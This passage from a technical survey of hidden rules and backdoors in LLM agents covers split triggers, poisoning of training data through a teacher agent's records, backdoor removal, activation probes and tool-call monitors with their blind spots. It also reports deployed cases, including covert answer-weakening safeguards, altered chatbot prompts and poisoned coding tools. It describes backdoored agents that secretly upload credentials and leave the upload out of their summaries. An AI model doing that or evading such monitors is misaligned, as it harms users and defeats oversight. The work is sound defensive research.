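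The comparison is also weaker evidence about placement than it seems, because the attacks differ in more than their stage. AdvAgent and DemonAgent are both tool attacks, but across the two GPT models and the same three tasks, AdvAgent averaged 88% and DemonAgent 33%. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst stages. Isolating the effect of placement would require testing the same rule with the same trigger in each place.

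The stages are also coarse. The memory stage combines document collections with an agent's own notes, although different people control the two. The tool stage covers tool results but not tool definitions, and no stage isolates the weights, the system prompt or the chat template.

Success rates also don't measure how easily an auditor would find an implant. A reviewer might spot a plain sentence in a system prompt within a minute, even if it works every time, while a rule in the weights that works one time in five could go unnoticed for years.

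BackdoorAgent reports that under the AgentPoison attack, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's goal in 98% of triggered coding runs but completed 57% of its tasks, compared with 59% without an attack. An operator who tracked only task completion would probably not have noticed the attack. BackdoorAgent also tested a detection method designed for single answers, which looks for tokens that the model gives unusually high probabilities. The differences were small and inconsistent, perhaps because an agent's harmful steps are mixed in with many ordinary ones.

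### A trigger in one part and the response in another

A backdoor can also be split between two parts of a system. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied an agent whose system prompt includes the user's name, location and IP address. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a folder of login keys, when the location was a certain city or the IP address was in a certain range. Other versions responded to the user's language or to a formal style. In the 14 versions where they retrained all the weights, the model took the harmful action in 90% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

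Someone reviewing this agent's system prompt would find a sentence such as "The user's location is Reykjavik." The sentence is true and contains no instruction, and the harness put it there for ordinary reasons. Comparing the prompt with an approved copy wouldn't help, because this field is supposed to vary by user.

Testing the model by itself can also miss this trigger if the tester leaves out the system prompt or always uses the same city. The haystack scanner might miss it too, because the scan starts from the markers that open a user's turn, and this trigger came earlier, in the system prompt. An examiner would probably have to start the scan in the system prompt instead, which nobody has tested.

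A better test would keep the model in its harness, repeat the same request and change one field at a time. With address ranges of the size used in the study, testing one address from each range would take 65,536 runs, which is feasible for a large company. Testing every range with each of 5,000 cities would take about 328 million runs.

The trigger can also arrive in a tool result. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to make a harmful tool call when a coding agent came across the trigger in a project it was working on. In tests on five open-source projects that the models hadn't seen in training, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The models almost never made the harmful call without the trigger. The text in the project didn't have to tell the agent to do anything.

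The attack's success rate depended heavily on the harness. Syros and colleagues had created the training examples with Claude Code, where the attack worked in 97% of tests with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In Codex, the rates were 37% and 63%. The team could also tie a backdoor to one harness, so an auditor who tests a downloaded model in a different harness from the customer's may miss the backdoor.

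The models' written reasoning gives auditors a better chance, because these models acknowledged the trigger there before acting on it. When the team removed such acknowledgements from the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. However, the larger model still carried out the attack in 61% of tests on tasks similar to its training. Syros and colleagues think that models larger than these might not need to spell out the trigger, so reasoning that doesn't mention a trigger would be weak evidence that a model has none.

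### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who can't find a trigger can still try to train the backdoor away. Huang and colleagues tested a method that first trains the model to have a second backdoor, with a known trigger, then trains it to behave normally when that trigger appears. The hope is that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The team tried 115 pairs of backdoors, and the second backdoor took hold in 100 of them. The first step alone had these effects on the original backdoor:

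- In 56 pairs, it was gone.
- In 19 pairs, the model still recognized the original trigger but no longer took the original action. In eight of these, the trigger instead set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.
- In 10 pairs, it survived in part.
- In 15 pairs, it survived.

The original action never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. A defender doesn't know the attacker's type of trigger, but could perhaps install one backdoor of each common type, which the team didn't test.

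The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. After this step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, even though the 40 runs included an unusually large share of backdoors that had survived the first step. Training the model to ignore the known trigger worked somewhat better than training it to announce the trigger and refuse, bringing the attack below 5% in 21 of 22 runs compared with 14 of 18.

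An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only 36% of them. But when the team then removed the defender's own backdoor, the attacker's backdoors fell below the 5% level in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are more encouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived standard safety training. One likely reason is that installing a second backdoor teaches the model a competing link between a trigger and an action. However, all the removal experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't directly check that the removal worked.

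Huang and colleagues also used a technique that estimates which output tokens each layer of the model is promoting. In one example, removal training restored normal answers, but the middle layers still showed traces of the model recognizing the original trigger. Before removal training, tokens related to the trigger were prominent in those layers even when the IP address was harmless, so an auditor might be able to find signs of such a backdoor without having the trigger. But the team had calibrated the technique on the backdoor's own training data, which an auditor wouldn't have, and had trained the model to write a fixed phrase when it recognized the trigger. Both probably made the signs easier to see.

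### From an agent's records into the weights

An implant can also move from one part of a system to another. Companies often train a small, cheap agent on records of a stronger agent at work. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed how text on a web page can end up as a rule in the small agent's weights:

1. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or in the output of a tool, for example to send the user's details to an outside server.
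2. The stronger agent, called the teacher, reads the instruction while collecting training examples and obeys it.
3. The record of its actions goes into the training data.
4. The smaller agent, called the student, learns from the record to do the same when it sees similar text.

The attacker does not need access to the training data or the model. A customer-service test used 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000, and a web-browsing test used 1,242 out of about 54,000. The poisoned web records had passed two automatic checks of the teacher's work.

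The trigger here was the hidden instruction itself, so the result could have been ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues also tested the student before training. It obeyed the instruction 17% of the time in the customer-service test and 41% in the web test, compared with 100% and about 92% after training. Training therefore made the student much more likely to obey, but the experiment doesn't show that a harmless-looking phrase could be planted as a trigger in the same way. Such phrases did work when the team put poisoned records directly into the training data, where 100 records were enough for a 97% success rate in the customer-service test.

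The student's success rate on customer-service tasks, its intended use, also rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer would have had good reason to deploy it.

Screening the records caught only some of the poisoned ones. The best of four safety models caught 69% of the poisoned web records without flagging any harmless ones. On the customer-service records, the model with the highest detection rate caught 21% of the poisoned records and also flagged half of the harmless ones. It often flagged records because of the addresses and credit card numbers that customer-service conversations normally contain. Even if the developer had deleted everything it flagged, 158 poisoned records would have remained.

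Once the rule is in the weights, cleaning up the web page or tool no longer removes it. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service test and every time in the web test. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks didn't help either, because an agent can leak data and still complete the task. Syros and colleagues likewise found that such training improved their coding models' ordinary skills but left the backdoor intact.

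A method that examines weight changes detected every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. These false alarms occurred mainly because the examples used to define normal behavior differed from the agent's real work. A developer with more representative examples might get better results, but someone who downloads a model often doesn't know enough about what it was trained to do to choose such examples.

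Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can both let an attacker run code on the machine of someone using a coding agent. Three of its authors also worked on the Kerkoporta experiments. The two routes call for different checks, because a company that trains its own agent can inspect the data, while one that downloads a checkpoint usually can't.

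Agents can also learn harmful behavior from tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines coding agents that modify themselves to score better on a benchmark. When the benchmark's tests required code with a backdoor, the best-scoring agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks. The model wrote the backdoor itself instead of using a tool to insert it, so reviewing the agent's tools alone would have missed it.

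When an implant has moved like this, the evidence of its origin may be at a different company from the model. The teacher's developer may have the only record of the web page, and the page may have changed since. Developers could record the source of every training example, so that investigators can trace a bad one and retrain from an earlier copy of the model without it. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cautions that records of origin, signatures and hashes don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. In Boisvert's experiment, an accurate record would have shown that the poisoned examples came from the developer's own teacher.

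## Tests of monitoring while the system runs

A monitor in the live system reads the activations for every input, including documents and notes that no auditor has seen, whereas an audit of activations before release covers only the prompts the auditor chose. But like Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents, a live monitor classifies only the current input.

### Comparing activations before and after outside text

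Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. If the model turns to the new task, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call this task drift. Their detector works in four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the user's request and records the activations at the last token.
2. It adds the outside text and records the activations at the last token again.
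3. It subtracts the first set from the second.
4. A linear classifier decides whether the difference looks like the effect of a new instruction.

In symbols, the classifier receives

$$\Delta(x) = \mathrm{Act}(x) - \mathrm{Act}(x_{\text{user}})$$

where $x$ is the full input and $x_{\text{user}}$ is the user's request alone. Because of the subtraction, the classifier doesn't need a list of legitimate requests.

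The team trained the classifier on encyclopedia paragraphs with harmless extra tasks inserted, then tested it on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the best layers reached at least 0.99. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, code and several languages, the classifier scored 0.934, and 0.989 after retraining. The team didn't test whether a classifier still works after somebody finetunes the model, so an operator should probably recheck it after every update.

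The subtraction can also miss a rule that is already in the system prompt at the first reading, because the rule is in both readings and may largely cancel out. An operator could take the first reading before adding memory notes and tool definitions, but the experiments covered only outside text that the model reads while doing a task.

A planted article that praises one hotel chain may contain no instruction. *RevPRAG* targets planted passages like this. It records the model's activations just before it answers, compares them with those from 100 labeled examples, and adopts the label of the closest. On five models and three sets of questions, it detected 97% to 99.9% of the answers caused by planted passages and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct answers. These false-alarm rates don't cover the wrong answers that live systems give for ordinary reasons.

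### Probes for agents

Because an agent may read dozens of outside texts during one task, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to check each step. The probe uses the activations just before the agent replies, without subtracting anything from them, to predict whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeys it.

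They tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters on AgentDojo. When the type of attack, the application and the system prompt were all new to the probe, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the team chose each model's best layer using the same test data. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks and 0.94 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, although its training data was in English.

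That probe also worked on transcripts from other models. The team had Qwen3-8B read each transcript and applied the probe to Qwen's activations. The results were close to those of the other models' own probes. A customer of a closed model could monitor the model's inputs this way. But Qwen's activations show only how the text affects Qwen, so this wouldn't reveal a rule in the closed model's weights.

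Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a problem with the usual way of testing prompt-injection probes. Without using the model, they reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from only seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. In AgentDojo, planted text arrives at predictable points and usually makes the tool output longer, so a probe can score well without detecting the planted instruction.

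They then built harmless cases that closely matched the attacks and added some of them to the training data. The table shows the median percentage of cases flagged at the default threshold across six models.

| What the agent had just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
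| A planted instruction in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| The same material without the planted text | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| A harmless request to a human reader | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |

Retraining removed most of the false alarms, but the probe then missed many plain-text attacks in new applications. This is a serious weakness for finding hidden rules, because many planted memories and tool descriptions read like ordinary office policies. Changing the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications helped, and the retrained probe then caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs probes for planted instructions on tool outputs in many of its products.

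### From a score to an alarm

AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one that keeps false alarms rare. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to predict from activations whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction, which is harder than detecting that it has read one. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. For other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test data.

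The test was small, used one 7-billion-parameter model and counted ten attempts at a task as a single case. In two of Gao's other experiments, adding activations to a text-based monitor clearly improved detection at low false-alarm rates. So the results don't show that activation monitors fail in general, but an operator can't judge such a monitor by its AUROC.

The extra computing is less of an obstacle. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small network that scores every token a 501-billion-parameter model processes. With one extra graphics processor, it reduced the server's output by 0.6%. When they set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. But the network was trained to detect people seeking help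 with cyberattacks, using over a million labeled passages, and nobody has comparable data for a hidden rule they haven't found yet.

Agents' prompts are long, and Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. They designed new probes for long inputs and passed only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. Operators also have to decide whether a response goes through or stops when a probe crashes or takes too long, and Khatri's software lets them choose.

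### Three ways to catch SilentCall

A monitor can also watch what an agent does. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to steal credentials once the system date reached 2026. From then on, the model answers a user's request with the correct tool call and adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials. The malicious call appeared in at least 99.6% of tests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it.

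The first of the team's four checks is a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the critical ones. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the language model cut this to 1.73% but raised the average delay to about half a second.

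The second check samples the model's answers to ordinary prompts at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common. The malicious call sometimes appears in these answers even without the trigger.

The third compares weights. For each part of the model, the team calculated

$$D = \max_w \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(w) - F_{\text{base}}(w) \right|$$

where $F(w)$ is the share of that part's numbers that are no larger than $w$, and kept the largest $D$. For the smaller model, this was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 after clean training. For the larger model, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The clean larger model had changed more than the backdoored smaller one, so an auditor can't use one fixed cutoff and has to train a clean model with the same recipe for comparison.

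| Check | What the examiner needs | Result | Can it work before the trigger arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call monitor | Tool calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call; flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones | No |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognize a malicious call | Malicious calls on 2–4% of ordinary prompts at the highest temperature; none from the clean models | Yes |
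| Weight comparison | The weights, the original model, and the training recipe and clean data | 1.5 to 2.2 times as much change as in the clean model | Yes |
| Safety and accuracy benchmarks | The model and a clean one for comparison | No reliable difference | No |

All the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that monitoring would catch other attacks. The sampling test also searched for that exact command, which a real auditor wouldn't know. An auditor who suspected a date trigger could find this one more easily by changing the date in the system prompt.

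The tool-call monitor is the only one of the four that could work wherever the rule is stored, because an upload looks the same whether the weights or a memory note caused it. The team tested it only with rules in the weights. It wouldn't catch a biased hotel recommendation, which involves no suspicious call.

### Records as evidence

In the main tests, SilentCall's replies never mentioned the upload. When the original Qwen models had the same call and its result in their context, they mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The backdoored models had learned not to mention it because the replies in their training examples never did. A user who read only the agent's summary would have missed the theft, but a log of tool calls would have shown it.

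A system can also describe itself wrongly when nobody has attacked it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. They compared Lita's claims about itself with the colleagues' ratings, the logs of everything it had written to memory, and the source code. They marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

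Lita stored facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes on how it had changed. The store of facts worked as designed. In the other two stores, similar entries were supposed to merge and gain confidence, but this never happened in 586 writes. The program compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, but Japanese text doesn't normally have spaces between words. Lita discarded 73.6% of its observations about users. Even so, the colleagues rated its memory at or above the middle of the scale.

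The same bug changed which notes survived. A full store was designed to drop the note with the lowest confidence, but because all the notes had the same confidence, it dropped the oldest. The design documents would therefore have misled an investigator tracing a planted note about how long it could last. Users could ask Lita to list what it remembered, but the list didn't show what it had discarded or merged.

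This was one small system, and the audit required logs and source code that users don't have. A hidden rule could also make an agent edit the logs if the agent can run shell commands on the machine that stores them, so the operator should keep them somewhere the agent can't write.

### False alarms at realistic volumes

If a fraction $r$ of tool calls is malicious, and a monitor catches a share $d$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

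$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and 10 of them are malicious. With SilentCall's rates ($d = 1$ and $f = 0.0173$), the monitor catches all 10 but also raises about 17,300 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,700 is real. Spending a minute on each alarm would take 288 hours every day. If 1% of the calls were malicious, 37% of the alarms would be real.

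Blocking every flagged call would avoid the need to check each one, but it would disrupt ordinary work. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1.73% of calls, the chance of at least one in a task with 40 tool calls is $1-(1-0.0173)^{40}$, or about 50%.

For half of the alarms to be real at this volume, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 100,000. Setting such a threshold with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent clean calls, according to Gao's formula for the minimum amount of data. Monitoring only calls that can do serious damage is probably more practical. If these made up 1% of the total and had the same false-alarm rate, the company would get about 170 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle.

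### Access, privacy and timing

Customers of closed models depend on the provider for activation monitoring, or have to use a stand-in model such as Qwen. They can inspect tool calls if they run the harness themselves.

Live monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because the monitor processes private emails, documents and memory notes. If operators keep only the scores, nobody can later check whether an alarm was real. Storing activations instead of text doesn't solve the privacy problem, since tools such as PRISM can recover instructions from them.

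If the instruction is in planted text, a monitor might catch it early, when the agent first reads it, even if it won't apply for weeks. The experiments on Abdelnabi's detector and its successors didn't test such delayed instructions. If the rule is in the model's weights, a tool-call monitor can't react until the trigger arrives. It can still prevent a leak of credentials if it blocks the call before it runs, but not if it only records the call. A date trigger makes this worse because every copy of the model starts misbehaving at about the same time, so there may be no early victim whose report could warn the others.

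## Cases from deployed systems

Unlike researchers who plant a rule in an experiment, outsiders investigating strange behavior in a deployed product first have to establish whether there is a rule, then which part of the system holds it and who put it there. In some of the best-documented cases, the provider or one of its employees added the rule.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its 319-page system card, a document about the model's testing and safeguards, described a restriction that would be invisible to users. A classifier would detect requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and Fable would then give a deliberately weakened answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers began to object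 within hours.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the card's three examples of how the software could weaken an answer:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a certain direction.
- Parameter-efficient finetuning produces a small set of extra weights, which the software can switch on for flagged requests.

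All three work while the system is running and do not change the main weights. In Matsuoka's formula, the classifier's verdict is the test $T$, and the rule is part of the harness $h$. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for vetted partners. An examiner who read those weights would probably have found no trace of the rule.

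Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester sending randomly chosen requests would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the limits at least once. A tester who asked about training infrastructure would have triggered them much sooner. Noticing the limits would have been harder, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mediocre one. To tell the difference, the tester would have needed the unrestricted model's answers to the same requests, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic could get.

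Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic described as apparent distress in the model and tracked with outward markers and probes on its activations. The version Anthropic launched caused no increase in apparent distress, so an auditor looking for it would have found nothing unusual.

Anthropic had published the rule, but in one paragraph of a very long document, and a user whose request triggered it would not have known. Whether the rule was hidden depends on whether publishing it counts as telling the user. People learned of it by reading about it, so nobody had to detect it by testing.

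### The objections and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic restricted these requests out of concern that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break the terms.

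Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and Anthropic's advantage would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about medical researchers whose work involves building AI. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhanded way.

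*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the limits would probably affect more work than Anthropic intended, because the company's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. It also notes that Anthropic already had an alternative to silent limits. For requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, Fable handed over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

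Anthropic explained this choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives. The argument about probing is sound, but an invisible safeguard is hidden from honest users too. Someone whose harmless request triggered the limits would not have known to complain, so outsiders could not have checked the claim about false positives.

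Anthropic apologized on June 10 and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests in its apps now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the fallback. On June 11 the company replaced the system card's description of the original limits and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited Anthropic for reacting quickly but said this did not fully restore the lost trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

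Visible safeguards also make a model easier to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The testers could report these figures separately because they knew which requests the safeguards had affected. With silent limits, they would have had a single mixed score and might have taken it for the model's real ability.

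### Rules that a provider can switch on at run time

Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Forethought uses the case to point out that software around the model could make Claude do the opposite, even though Anthropic trains it toward that standard. Forethought notes that such a change would be much easier to hide than a change to the training target. A company could switch it on and off quickly, and could in theory aim it at one political party or one person. Governments might also press companies to use it for the governments' own purposes.

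Forethought offers no evidence that any provider does this, and in the Fable case the provider disclosed the rule itself. But the technical point is hard to dispute, since Anthropic had built and launched the mechanism. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system. It admits that pledges give fairly weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

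A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it is to settle such suspicions from outside. Users claimed on social media that Claude was working against them, particularly in AI research (Stenlund, *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, 2026). Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026). The company said it had removed the original Fable safeguards in June and attributed some of the recent reports to the model being overcautious (iClarified, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026).

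A bad answer by itself could be an ordinary mistake, overcaution by the model, or the result of a change the provider made to the harness. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code made it worse, and such a change can affect everyone without any trigger. To show that a trigger exists, users would have to send many pairs of requests that differ only in whether they involve AI research, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which is which. That could reveal a difference in the answers but not which part of the system causes it. Anthropic could narrow down the cause using its records of which requests its classifiers flagged and what text the model received.

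Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the newer pair is still one underlying model with different safeguards. An audit of that model's weights would cover both products, but not the safeguards that differ between them.

### Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025 its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Musk founded xAI and owns X. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

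This conditional rule had a fairly narrow trigger, since it mattered only when someone asked about misinformation and the relevant sources mentioned either man. Users caught it because the instruction appeared in the reasoning Grok displayed. Without that display, they would have seen only an answer that left out two names, which is much weaker evidence of a hidden rule.

The second change came on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorized modification directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. These off-topic replies made the problem noticeable without an audit, but an instruction limited to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

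Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review and would set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that anyone could review each change.

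Publishing the prompt makes it easy to spot a suspicious sentence and see when it appeared. But users can't confirm that xAI's servers send the published text to the model, and an employee who can bypass a review may also be able to bypass publication. The published files wouldn't show a steering vector or a rule in the weights either.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that May. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the change of May 14, and the timing alone doesn't establish that the change caused it. An investigator with logs of the assembled prompts could ask the same questions using the prompts from before and after the change and compare the answers.

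### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders can test more explanations if a company has released the model's weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, the security company that published the study, ran the downloaded model directly because DeepSeek's app and API may have filters of their own.

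The team wrote 50 coding tasks on subjects such as web development and cryptography, and varied one phrase in the system prompt that had no bearing on the task, such as a statement that the model was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tested 121 configurations, running each task five times in each, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated the security of each answer on a five-point scale. As a check, a person rated 85 of the answers, and the language model was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases.

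When the prompt contained no political or other added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. There were 121 configurations with only 250 answers each, so chance could explain a difference of this size in one of them. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, each led to significantly less secure code.

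In a follow-up, the team asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The result looked finished but had no working login checks, so anyone could open the administration page and see sensitive user data. Every time the team repeated the request, the website had severe flaws. Requests for a football fan club's website produced some flaws, but much less serious ones.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one sentence. These refusals had to come from the model itself, because CrowdStrike ran the weights without any separate filter. On DeepSeek's own app, such a filter could have replaced the answer at the last moment. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the same experiment on Fable.

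The test showed where the trigger sits, but not whether anyone put it there on purpose. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on politically acceptable answers may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. If so, the trigger is an unintended result of training. The researchers say they don't have enough information to choose between explanations. DeepSeek's training records would be the obvious place to look.

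CrowdStrike found the condition partly because political topics were easy to guess. A list of 121 configurations would probably have missed an equally large effect tied to an obscure subject. A standard coding benchmark whose system prompt didn't mention Tibetan customers would have shown only the 19% rate.

### Implants from outsiders

Most confirmed cases of outside tampering involve the software and text around a model. In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious instruction to delete files and cloud resources into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as an extension to the editor VS Code. The attacker used a badly configured access token to alter the extension's public source code, and Amazon shipped the altered version to its users. Outside security researchers reported the change, and Amazon withdrew the version. Amazon said that an error in the malicious code had prevented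 it from running.

This implant was in the harness. It was durable because it would have survived a restart, but it was not latent because it needed no trigger. Anyone who compared the new source code with the previous version could have seen it, but an audit of the model would have found nothing wrong.

The Mini Shai-Hulud worm of May 2026 used another part of the harness, the hooks in coding agents' configuration. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when triggered by a certain event, such as the start of a session. Because the harness runs the command itself, the model doesn't have to follow a malicious instruction, or even see one. Matsuoka counts executable hooks among the places that can hold a dormant rule. To find a malicious hook, an auditor has to read the agent's configuration files on the machine where it works, since the weights and prompt logs may show no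 sign of it.

In a campaign that came to light in September 2025, the implant was in the code of a tool, an MCP server called postmark-mcp that let agents send email. The first fifteen versions were clean, but the next added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi Security, a company that monitors software packages, noticed the change in behavior. The tool's description did not have to mention the copying, so reading or pinning the description would not have been enough. The model worked as intended, whereas laboratory attacks with poisoned descriptions achieve much the same theft by misleading it.

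### Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft described a case that closely resembles the hotel rule. Some companies' websites had buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saved that instruction, a question about the company's line of business could trigger it weeks later.

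Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links in which the planted request was readable, and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, and don't show how many assistants stored the request or changed their advice because of it. Finding that out would require reading the memories assistants saved about users and comparing answers with and without the planted request.

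These prompts apparently came from ordinary businesses looking for customers, which makes the practice harder to police than malware. As with the hotel note, often only the user can tell whether a saved preference is genuine.

### Vulnerable tools and malicious tools

Scans of public registries give some idea of how common vulnerable and malicious tools and skills are. A vulnerable tool has a flaw that somebody could exploit, usually because its developer made a mistake, while a malicious tool is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. Only a malicious tool can be an implant, though it may just be ordinary malware.

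In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers for general security vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 agent skills from public registries. Its critical issues included malware and planted instructions, but also mistakes such as exposed passwords, so Snyk had people confirm the malicious cases separately. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, and looked only for malicious ones.

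| Scan | Sample | Vulnerable or otherwise risky | Confirmed malicious |
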